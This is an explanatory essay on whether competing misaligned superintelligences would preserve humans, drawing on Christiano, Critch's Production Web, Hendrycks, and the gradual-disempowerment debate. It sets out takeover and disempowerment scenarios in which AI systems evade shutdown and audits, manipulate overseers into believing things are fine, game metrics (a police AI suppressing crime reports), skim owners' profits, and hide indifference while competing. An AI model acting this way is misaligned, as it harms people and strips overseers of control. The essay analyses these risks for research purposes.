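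Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is more convincing about welfare than about survival. A system that wants people to flourish has to get many things right, and they are probably correct that most ways of caring slightly would leave out something important. Merely leaving people alive requires much less. A species can survive without living well, as many cows do because people find them useful. Someone can also care about a species' welfare but not its survival. One participant in the 2023 discussion liked chickens and wished them well, but would not have minded a future without any.

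Slight care is even less likely to leave people in control. In the most generous version of Christiano's argument, people would get a billionth of the universe to use as they like, which would still be an enormous amount. But they would keep it only as long as the system wanted them to, and they would have no say over the rest.

### Where the participants stand

During the exchange, Soares said that Christiano had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people around and alter them to suit itself. He was willing to give this a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. In the 2025 supplement, he and Yudkowsky still argued that hoping for an AI to care slightly about people is a mistake, and that an AI is unlikely to keep even a few happy people in a "terrarium".

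Greenblatt's estimates are similar to Christiano's. If misaligned AIs took over, he would expect about half of all people to die, and he puts the chance of complete extinction at about 25 per cent. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that to industrial growth, 5 to the takeover itself and 4 to systems that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

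Greenblatt counts people as dead if a system has drastically altered them without their consent, so his figures already allow for some of the outcomes that worry Soares. He differs from Soares in thinking those outcomes are much less likely, not in what he counts as death.

Carlsmith accepts part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. He agrees that if a system pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, the result will be roughly worthless to people unless the system gives real weight to something exactly right. He thinks developers should avoid building such systems and aim for ones that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. A refusal to take certain actions can tolerate more error than a plan for the whole future. But this advice is about what to build, so it is less reassuring once several misaligned superintelligences exist.

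### One caring system or ten

Most of this debate concerns a single AI, or a group of AIs that acts as one. Soares expected a single system to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he did not expect long fights over resources. If several systems hold comparable power, it matters how many of them care about people.

Suppose there are ten misaligned superintelligences, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of caring enough about people to give up resources to keep them alive. The chance that none does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 97 per cent. The chance that all ten do is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

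The 97 per cent chance applies to harms that one system can prevent alone, such as hunger, and the 6 in a million chance to harms that can be prevented only if all ten hold back, such as overheating the planet. If eight of the ten holding back were enough, the chance would still be only about 1 in 600. Even if each system had an 85 per cent chance of caring, the chance that all ten cared would be only about 20 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent, each system would need about a 93 per cent chance of caring.

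A single caring system might still save people even if it could not stop the others from ruining the environment. Greenblatt notes that an AI with an extremely small motivation to keep people alive might let the oceans boil but give people a shelter. Life there might be poor, and the people inside would depend entirely on the AI that owned it.

With more systems, it is also more likely that at least one has a harmful preference. Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 8 per cent that AIs' active motives would lead to many deaths. If that chance applied independently to each of ten systems, there would be about a 57 per cent chance that at least one had such motives. The caring systems would then have to protect people from a rival as well as from side effects.

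### Who would pay

Protecting people would also take a larger share of a system's resources if it acted alone. If protection takes a billionth of all resources, a system that owns a tenth of them has to give up a hundred-millionth of its own. The systems would lose little if they all waited a month, but Christiano points out that going even a couple of days faster could win one system a much larger share of the total. A caring system that waited alone might therefore lose most of what it had.

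Even when one system has enough resources to protect people by itself, each caring system would prefer that another do it, because people would survive either way. Economists call this free riding. Suppose people's survival is worth 10 units of resources to each caring system, and securing it takes 5. A system that knows it is the only one that cares will protect people, since it comes out 5 units ahead. If two systems care, each does best when the other provides the protection.

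If the two systems must decide at the same time without talking, one stable outcome is for each to act to save people with a probability of one half. Each then does equally well by acting, which gains it 5 units, or by waiting, which gives it an even chance of gaining 10. There is a one in four chance that neither acts and people die, although both systems wanted to save them. With ten caring systems, each acts about 7 per cent of the time, and the chance that none of them acts rises to about 46 per cent.

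The danger is much smaller if protecting people takes as few resources as Christiano believes. If each of the ten valued protection a thousand times as much as the resources it required, the chance that none of them would provide it would be only about 1 in 2,000. Superintelligences could also talk to one another and agree on which of them should provide it, or each contribute a share. Free riding is therefore mainly a problem when they care only just enough to make protection worthwhile.

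If no system cares enough to protect people alone, several would have to share the burden. Suppose protection takes 10 units of resources and each of three systems would give up at most 5 units for it. Together they would give up as many as 15, so all three would gain by contributing equally. But any one of them could keep its share by pretending not to care, as long as the other two still contributed. Those two would have to give 5 units each, the most they are willing to give, so the arrangement would end if protection took slightly more. Rivals may find it hard to check how much a system really cares about people, especially if it has a reason to hide it.

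### Why ten systems may not be ten separate chances

The calculation for ten systems assumes that each one's chance of caring about people is independent of the others'. This is unlikely if developers train them in similar ways. Today's leading companies train their models on much of the same human writing and then reward them for similar kinds of behaviour. If this training produces real concern for people in one system, or only the appearance of it, it will probably do the same in the others.

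In the table, each system still has a 30 per cent chance of caring. In the middle column, there is an even chance that all ten turn out the same way, and otherwise they are independent.

| | Independent | Partly alike | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cares | 97% | 64% | 30% |
| All ten care | 0.0006% | 15% | 30% |

If the systems are similar, it is less likely that at least one of them will protect people, but much more likely that all of them will. Similarity is therefore bad for people when one protector would be enough, but it helps when their safety depends on every system limiting its waste heat. Developers who wanted to make it more likely that at least one system protects people would train their systems in different ways, which would make it less likely that all of them limit their waste heat.

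Similar systems may also share a mistaken idea of what people want. Ten systems that all cared about the same altered version of humanity would count as ten caring systems in the table, but none would protect people as they are. The figures also hold only if systems keep whatever concern they start with, and competition between them might remove it.

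## The Production Web: competition between automated companies

Competition could kill everyone even if none of the competitors wanted that. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in the Production Web, a scenario from his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The essay is mostly invented stories about the future. In these stories, companies start with ordinary business software, and the companies that grow are those that let nothing slow production. If superintelligences competed in the same way, one that cared slightly about people might lose ground whenever it spent resources on them.

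### From management software to a closed economy

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build competing management assistant software, which studies a firm's cash flow, workflow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels between colleagues. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, including some chief executives. Firms that automate less begin to fall behind and come under pressure to automate more.

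The most automated firms negotiate faster and can handle more deals, and they increasingly trade with one another. Critch mentions companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together these companies can operate without input from outside the group. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received very generous retirement packages.

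Up to this point most people are better off, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its own industry, but its actual goals are encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for an audit. Lawsuits fail because competition law requires evidence of harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet.

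By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut the companies down, because their factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do is useful to people. Farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need and the machines do not, gradually run out.

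The ending resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot depletes whatever its goal leaves out. Critch also explains how people could get into that position. At each step somebody has a good reason to hand over a little more control, and the benefits arrive long before the harm.

### What changes between the versions

Critch tells the story four times, with different events leading to the same end.

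| Version | What software takes over first | Why governments fail to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Running companies | Digital currencies leave no paper trail |
| Engineering first | Writing software | As above |
| Banks adapt | Running companies | Countries loosen their rules to attract the companies |
| Autonomous organisations | Making deals | The changes are fast and seem beneficial |

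In the second version, engineers automate their own jobs with coding software before anyone automates management. Some companies use that software to build automated negotiators, and one later builds software that makes management decisions. The outcome is the same, because both kinds of work end up automated.

The third version gives human institutions a better chance. Banks automate and keep up with the companies' transactions, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies spend their money and how that spending will benefit society. But some countries adopt looser rules, and their economies boom when the companies move there. Stricter countries either loosen their rules too or lose influence. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

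The fourth version takes little more than a year. A fictional company launches a digital currency and releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, which in this story are programs that find business deals, arrange them by email and keep part of the profit. Five are running after a month and dozens after two. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One of them buys up property firms and gives away solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day and then 100,000 a day by the end of the year. As a result, few people want to stop it.

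Early in the second year, three of these organisations start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until it runs out of materials. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. To avoid a conflict, the three organisations divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each expands as fast as it can within its own. The agreement keeps the peace between them but doesn't protect people, who die as they do in the other versions.

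### A process that survives changes in who runs it

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

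A feedback loop usually keeps such a process going. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. A company that slows down loses business to faster ones, so the economy as a whole keeps speeding up. Removing or reforming one company does not end the competition. Critch sees a similar process in rival states deterring threats with threats, which in another of his stories leads to a flash war between automated weapons.

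People could try to give every system a strong preference against pushing people aside, or they could reduce the competition itself, for example through agreements that make cooperation more profitable. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. If every superintelligence is already misaligned, the first approach has failed and only the second remains. He also points out that some of these processes are good, and mentions a proposal for firms to compete at providing AI regulation.

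The four versions show what he means by robustness, but they are weak evidence that a real economy would behave this way, because he wrote them all to end in extinction. Whether competition is strong enough to produce that ending depends on how much advantage a company gains by neglecting people.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the essay, Christiano asked why a company run by an AI that served its owners would stop benefiting them. Such a company could automate as fully as the others, join the same trade network and produce as efficiently. It would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. Competition requires companies to produce a great deal, not to value production for its own sake. If food or oxygen ran short, a company that served its owners would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He concluded that the companies in the story must be badly misaligned,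 and that the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, and insists even when the executive warns that its decisions will suit the members less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they never manage to agree. Small shortfalls can also compound, so that a system that keeps 99.99 per cent of what matters at each step keeps practically nothing after a million steps.

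Christiano thought this example supported his own view. He considers an AI that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further and further from what they really want to be a typical case of misalignment. The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with him, added that governments with honest and very capable AI advisers would learn where the competition was leading. He argued that only a handful of powers would have to agree to stop it, and that they have so far avoided a nuclear war. Critch was less sure. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by giving up control of their technology, compared with at most about a 3 per cent chance for a takeover by a single system.

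Christiano seems to be right about companies whose AI reliably serves its owners, since Critch never quite explains why such companies would have to lose. But if every superintelligence is misaligned, the story meets the condition that Christiano said it needed. Shulman's reassurance also no longer applies, because governments would have no advisers they could trust.

Christiano's second argument also applies to misaligned systems. He thinks preserving what people value would take so little of a company's resources that it would hardly put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Critch agreed that the long-run burden of supporting people is tiny, but he worried about the early years, when companies that pursue only power might quickly get ahead of the rest.

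### Natural selection among machines

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AIs over humans, and selfish AIs over considerate ones. Selection doesn't require genes or living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions that are enough to produce it: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.

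Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. Companies and armies will want different systems for different purposes, which gives variation. Developers base new systems on old ones, and rivals imitate whatever works, so later systems resemble earlier ones. Some systems will also attract more users or gain more resources than others. Selection could then work very quickly, because it depends on the number of generations, and a new version of a program can follow the last one within minutes.

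He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, and another might tell its AI not to get caught. The second AI will usually do at least as well as the first, because it has more options and can still obey the law whenever that works better. A harm-averse system would be at the same kind of disadvantage, because its rule against harming people as a means excludes some plans that an indifferent rival could use.

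Hendrycks also considers how evolution has produced cooperation, and finds that most of the mechanisms would leave people out. Animals return favours when they expect to benefit later, but superintelligences would gain little from human favours. Animals help their relatives, and AI systems are much more closely related to one another than to us. Cooperative groups often defeat uncooperative ones, but a group of machines would gain nothing by including people who slowed it down.

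People currently choose which AI systems to buy and copy, so selection also favours systems that are useful to people. In an economy like the Production Web, where machines are the main customers as well as the main producers, selection would instead favour systems that are useful to other machines.

Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows only that some selection will occur. Hendrycks accepts that its strength is a separate matter, which depends on how quickly systems adapt, how much they vary and how intensely they compete. Weak selection might take longer than the age of the universe to remove a small amount of care.

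### How fast a caring system falls behind

Suppose two systems start with the same income and grow by reinvesting it. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends a share *s* on people and so grows at (1 − *s*) times the first's rate. By the time the first has doubled its income *n* times, the second has doubled its income (1 − *s*) × *n* times. The second's income as a fraction of the first's is therefore 2⁻ˢⁿ, which falls to one half when *n* equals 1/*s*.

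| Share spent on people | Rival's doublings until the caring system is half its size | Relative size after 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| One millionth | 1 million | 99.99% |
| Earth's share of sunlight (4.5 parts in ten billion) | About 2 billion | More than 99.99999% |

Two billion doublings are physically impossible if growth requires energy. Going from present human energy use to the full output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings. Using all of the roughly 100 billion stars in our galaxy takes another 37, and using a billion such galaxies takes 30 more. Over all 111 doublings, a system that spent 1 per cent of its income on people would fall to a little under half the size of its rival, and one that spent 10 per cent would fall to about a two-thousandth. These numbers are only a rough guide, because better technology could make the systems richer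 without more energy, and expansion through space would eventually be too slow for steady doubling.

Christiano made a similar estimate in his exchange with Critch. If an economy saves 99 per cent of its income on average and one participant saves only 95 per cent, he thought that participant's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. He added that taxes and wars redistribute far more than that. The reasoning used in the table gives a smaller fall of about 31 per cent, which strengthens his argument.

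Selection also requires systems to differ in how much they spend on people. Suppose systems that spend 10 per cent of their resources on people hold half of all resources, and systems that spend nothing hold the other half. The average is then 5 per cent. After the systems that spend nothing have doubled ten times, the average is 3.3 per cent, and after a hundred doublings it is about 0.01 per cent. More generally, the average falls at a rate equal to the growth rate of a system that spends nothing multiplied by the variance of the share that systems spend on people. If every system spends 10 per cent, the variance is zero and the average stays at 10 per cent. Systems with similar training could therefore keep spending generously on people for a long time, until one of them changed or a new system that spent nothing arrived.

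### Which kinds of care competition would remove

In the table, spending on people rises in step with income. A system that kept people at a fixed standard of living would spend a fixed amount instead and do much better. If it starts with income *Y* and always spends *C* on people, then by the time its rival has doubled *n* times, its income is (*Y* − *C*) × 2ⁿ + *C*, compared with *Y* × 2ⁿ for the rival. As *n* grows, the ratio of the two incomes approaches 1 − *C*/*Y*. A system that starts by spending a tenth of its income on people therefore ends up a tenth smaller than its rival, however long they compete.

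So competition would be unlikely to end care that does no more than keep people alive. A system with ten times the energy humanity uses today could supply everyone at the present level with a tenth of it. If its energy then doubled ten times, this would take about a ten-thousandth. People would end up with far less wealth than the machines, but they wouldn't be poorer than they are now.

A system that gave people a constant share of its growing wealth would lose much more. At 10 per cent, it would be a thousandth of its rival's size after a hundred doublings. If the most generous systems fall behind, people can share fully in a machine economy only if the systems reach an agreement or are all equally generous.

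Restraint could put a system at an even greater disadvantage. Suppose a caring system stops expanding on Earth to limit waste heat, before it can move its industry into space. Its rivals keep expanding, and its size relative to theirs halves every time they double. It would soon be too small for its restraint to make any difference to the temperature, so competition would remove the restraint needed to keep the planet cool.

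Leaving people in control would also put a system at a disadvantage because people are slow. If waiting for human approval makes each doubling in size take 10 per cent longer, a system falls to half its rival's size after the rival has doubled 11 times. If approval makes each doubling take twice as long, this happens after the rival has doubled twice. Critch's boards face the same choice between control and speed when they cancel their meetings. A system might avoid the delay by asking people only about rare and important decisions, but the faster its rivals moved, the fewer such decisions it could submit without falling behind.

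These results support Christiano on survival and Critch on control. They also explain why the early years in Critch's account matter. A system that began with only twice the energy humanity now uses would have to give up half of it to support everyone, and would end up half the size of its rival. If ten such systems shared the burden equally, each would end up only 5 per cent smaller than it otherwise would. A system that cared about people but had to support them alone might wait to do so until it was larger.

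### When a small lead decides everything

Falling slightly behind is harmless if a system can keep what it has. But in some contests, a small lead is enough to take everything. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller, a company whose prices are 1 per cent higher may lose all its sales. A war between two systems could also end with the slightly stronger one owning what both had. Christiano himself thought that competition would cause harm mainly through wars, or through a race into space in which nobody's property was secure.

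Economists often model such contests by raising each side's resources to a power *m*, and setting each side's chance of winning in proportion to the result. The larger *m* is, the more resources matter and the less luck does. If a system spends 1 per cent of its resources on people and an otherwise equal rival spends none, the system's chance of winning is 49.7 per cent when *m* is 1, about 27 per cent when *m* is 100, and about 1 in 23,000 when *m* is 1,000.

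The smallest forms of care survive even this. A system that gave up only Earth's share of sunlight would still have a 49.99 per cent chance of winning if *m* were a million. In nearly any real contest, luck would matter more than so small a disadvantage. The danger is greater for care that takes a small share of resources in the long run but a large share at the time of the contest, such as feeding everyone while the machine economy is still young.

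Systems that care about humans might also have fewer allies. The researcher Wei Dai suggested that groups whose members share the same values could outcompete mixed groups because they would cooperate more easily, for example by sharing research freely. Critch thinks this favours simple goals such as maximising production, since two systems that both aim to increase output can easily make a deal, while agreements to protect something as complicated as human values tend to break down. Christiano replied that companies that gave their discoveries to competitors would do worse and disappear. This is a good objection for companies competing for profit, but it is weaker for superintelligences that share a final goal, because each would gain from the other's success.

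### Growing first and caring later

A system could grow as fast as its rivals by spending nothing on people while it competes, then use its wealth for other purposes once the race is over. Shulman made this case in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people who have rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could also expand at close to the maximum speed. If the two split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

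Christiano developed a more general version, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent. If people controlled 99 per cent of resources, they could divide into 99 groups, each copying the AI that held the remaining 1 per cent, and expect to keep about 99 per cent.

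Critics of the assumption doubted that people could copy plans too subtle for them to understand. That problem would not apply to a slightly caring superintelligence, which could understand an indifferent rival's plans as well as the rival did. Competition would also not select against caring, since a patient caring system would behave exactly like an indifferent one until the competition ended. Hendrycks argues that societies have never managed to eliminate selfishness for a similar reason, which is that selfish people behave well when others are watching.

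Patience protects a system's values much better than it protects the people alive today. The Eudaimonians could expand at full speed for a million years and then create as many happy people as they liked. A system that cares about existing people can't postpone feeding them, and if it lets the oceans boil in the meantime, they will die and only other people will benefit from its later generosity. It would have to support them from the start, when doing so takes a larger share of its income than it would later.

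The race might also have no clear end. As long as rivals remain, a system has a reason to keep growing, and it may build many successors as it does. Each successor has to inherit a concern for people that has never yet affected its predecessors' behaviour. If a copying error removes that concern, the system will not become less competitive, and no one outside it will be able to see the error.

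## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence over what happens even if rival superintelligences left them alive and well fed. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper from January 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work, attention and consent. If AI ended that dependence, people would have less and less say, even if no AI tried to seize power.

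Humanity could gradually lose influence without anyone intending it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to interactions among many agents. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough to prevent it. Misaligned superintelligences would probably make it more likely, since they would not have the goal of keeping people involved.

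### What people supply and how AI could replace it

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make food, clothes and houses partly because workers spend their wages on them. If AI does the same work better and for less money, wages fall, and companies sell more to one another and less to people. People also lose influence over economic decisions once AI makes those decisions better than human managers do.

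People could begin to lose influence before any AI works alone. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects different values from those of people working without AI. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still do some of it.

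Culture has depended on people to create it, pass it on and give it their attention. A belief that made its followers stop working or eating would tend to disappear along with them. Once machines do the work, a society can adopt ideas that are bad for people without becoming poorer or weaker, so harmful ideas can last much longer. The researcher Tom Davidson, who criticises much of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks this is one of its best points.

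Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced to. People can influence a government by refusing to do these things. If machines fund the state, staff its offices and guard its buildings, refusing gives people much less influence.

When people lose influence in one of these systems, they lose it faster in the others. When wages fall, people have less money to support newspapers, political parties and court cases. Companies can pay for AI-made content that presents further automation as normal, and voters who accept that view are less likely to object. A government that earns more from machines has a reason to relax its rules on them, which lets companies replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states much more influence over culture, making it harder for people to organise against any of this.

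### A government that lives on machine output

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of machines and land. The government taxes all of this income at 30 per cent and spends 8 units on schools and clinics. Without those services, people could earn only half as much. Later, machines raise output to 1,000 while wages fall to 20, and the schools and clinics still cost 8.

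| | Wage economy | Machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Spending saved by closing schools and clinics | 8 | 8 |
| Tax lost by closing them | 9 | 3 |

In the wage economy, even a government that cares only about revenue keeps the schools and clinics open, because it would lose 1 unit by closing them. In the machine economy, it would gain 5 units by closing them. Strikes would also put much less pressure on the government. If everyone stopped working in the wage economy, it would lose at least 60 per cent of its revenue, and probably more, because many machines would stop too. In the machine economy, it would lose 2 per cent.

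Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, sums up a similar argument by Drago and Laine, that states and companies won't care about people they don't need. The example suggests this is too strong. The schools and clinics took 27 per cent of revenue in the wage economy but take less than 3 per cent in the machine economy. The government has less reason to look after people, but it can afford to much more easily. A government that cared about people only slightly might still look after them, so their welfare would depend on what those in charge wanted.

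*Position* (2026) compares this future with countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it describes as earning most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. The comparison supports the claim that a state can fund itself without most of its people, and that its rulers then have less reason to share power. The paper argues that governments should tax AI use soon, before they lose their reason to look after citizens.

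But oil alone doesn't determine how a government treats people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Older institutions and the wishes of rulers matter too. Oil states also need people as police, soldiers and officials, whereas a state run by superintelligences might not. Most importantly, an oil well has no goals, so humans always control the oil money. Oil states are therefore evidence that most people can lose influence to a small group, but not that everyone can lose it to machines.

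### Getting what can be measured

Christiano had described a related process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks machine learning will make it much easier to reach goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages and see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use trial and error in the same way to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

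One of Christiano's examples is the difference between preventing crime and reducing the number of reported crimes. Suppose a police AI needs ten hours to prevent a burglary but one hour to discourage a victim from reporting one. In 1,000 hours, it can cut reports by 100 through prevention or by 1,000 through discouragement. If the city judges the AI by the number of reports, the AI will choose discouragement, even though it does not want to harm the victims.

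Christiano expects the same to happen in business and politics. Companies seeking profit would increasingly manipulate their customers and capture their regulators. Lawmakers would produce convincing stories about problems they had not solved. Investors would still own shares and try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

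At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. As the economy became more complicated, they would need machines to choose the measures too, and those machines would also pursue something easy to measure. Some countries might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind. Many people would sense that something was wrong without knowing what to change. Experts would disagree about whether things were getting worse, because people would be getting richer for a while. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The second part of his essay describes a sudden collapse instead, caused by systems that seek influence for themselves.

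Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop serving people, and Christiano explains why people might not find out in time. A misaligned superintelligence could know that people felt safe without being safe and still have no reason to correct them. Christiano's explanation could therefore apply even if his systems seem too crude, given that a superintelligence would probably understand the difference between safety and a low number of reports.

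### How much work people had delegated by 2026

Some companies already delegate a large share of their work to AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

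Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. Humans still supervised the work that Claude "led". A person can choose what to build and leave the writing to a machine, so the share of code does not measure how many decisions machines make. A company that develops AI is also likely to use it earlier and more heavily than a hospital or a ministry would.

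People have always delegated work without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that they normally keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Anthropic's figures don't show either loss, but they do suggest growing dependence. If people write less than a fifth of the code, they would have to write more than five times as much to produce the same amount without Claude. A company is less likely to take work back the more it would lose by doing so, even if it keeps the right to.

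### Whether people could own their way to a better result

Davidson's main objection is that people who earn no wages can still own the machines. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and the human share of wealth does not fall. Like Christiano in his reply to Critch, he sees no reason for competition to change this. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. He expects wealth to become very concentrated but to remain owned by humans.

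Kulveit answered in the comments that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that people can lose control of money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, but the king has almost no say in how the revenue is used. The authority descends from officials who collected customs from about the thirteenth century, when the king could use the money himself. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made a similar point in an interview with Rob Wiblin, saying that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet missed most of the new wealth.

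Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and James II was overthrown, so later British kings had good reason to give way to Parliament. This history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual decline. Aristocrats are a better comparison, because they lost influence largely as other people's wealth grew faster than theirs, and many stayed rich.

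Davidson's argument also assumes that misaligned AI doesn't sabotage the owners' investments. If every superintelligence were misaligned, people would have to trust their wealth to systems with other goals. Suppose people own everything at first, but the systems that invest for them keep part of the profit for their own projects. Everyone reinvests, and the economy doubles ten times.

| Share of profit the systems keep | Growth in people's wealth | Share of all wealth people still own |
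|---|---|---|
| 1% | 974-fold | 95% |
| 10% | 613-fold | 60% |
| 50% | 58-fold | 6% |
| 99% | 1.1-fold | 0.1% |

If the systems keep half the profit, people become 58 times richer but end up with 6 per cent of all wealth. They might not complain, since their living standards would have risen at every step. Indifferent systems would keep as much as they could without losing their clients, and clients could get a better deal only if some system offered one.

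In Davidson's version of the argument, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems are misaligned but don't seek power. To keep up with others, people have to use systems that spend more than 99 per cent of their output on the systems' own aims. People's beliefs change to justify this, and the hundreds of officials and executives who could stop it don't trust one another enough to agree. Davidson finds this story coherent but less worrying than AI that seeks power. If alignment is solved, he thinks the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

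### Whether people could vote or legislate

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a legal form called the A-corp for AI agents, also responds to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. Davidson argues that the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He thinks that because the change would be gradual, people could learn from its early stages and respond better later than they could today.

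Kulveit doubts that formal power would still give people real influence. Governments do many things in the king's name that the king didn't choose, and he thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. An AI loyal to an institution might therefore leave the institution's human head with little to do except sign papers. Davidson asks why the head wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

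That is a good question if the AI is honest and accepts changes to its goals, but misaligned superintelligences might not meet either condition. Voters would depend on them for information about the economy, and parliaments would depend on them to carry out new laws. A parliament could tax machine income, but if machines also kept the accounts and collected the money, the tax would work only with their cooperation. Voting and legislation are much more promising before people become this dependent, so it is risky to wait for the problem to become clearer.

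People's beliefs may also change before they vote. Davidson thinks human buyers would limit this, because they would pay for culture that helped them and copy people who were doing well. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what buyers want, and that people with very little money already influence very rich people through social media. Another commenter said the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who opposed its interests, because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI could make good writing so plentiful that people could choose content that favoured their interests, even if only 1 per cent of it did. That would help them notice what they were losing, provided somebody still produced such content and they could tell it was honest.

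### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat people as too passive. He says they include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which Jedlička thinks may help them organise.

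He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies, so some countries might limit AI while others let it spread. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, and it might prevent anyone from building it.

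His criticism is persuasive for the years before superintelligence, when companies and governments still need people, but less so once several superintelligences exist. Strikes work because employers lose something when workers leave, but in the machine economy described above the state would lose only 2 per cent of its revenue. Jedlička notes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social upheavals or steer them. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they lived in peace with AI.

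Differences between countries could matter more. If people stayed in charge of one country, humanity would still have some influence. But that country would have to defend itself against neighbours with much faster-growing machine economies, or hope they left it alone.

### Whether the systems would hand influence back

If people realised how much influence they had lost and asked for it back, an indifferent system would agree only if that helped its own projects. It might let people keep elections and ceremonies that changed nothing important, as an easy way to avoid trouble.

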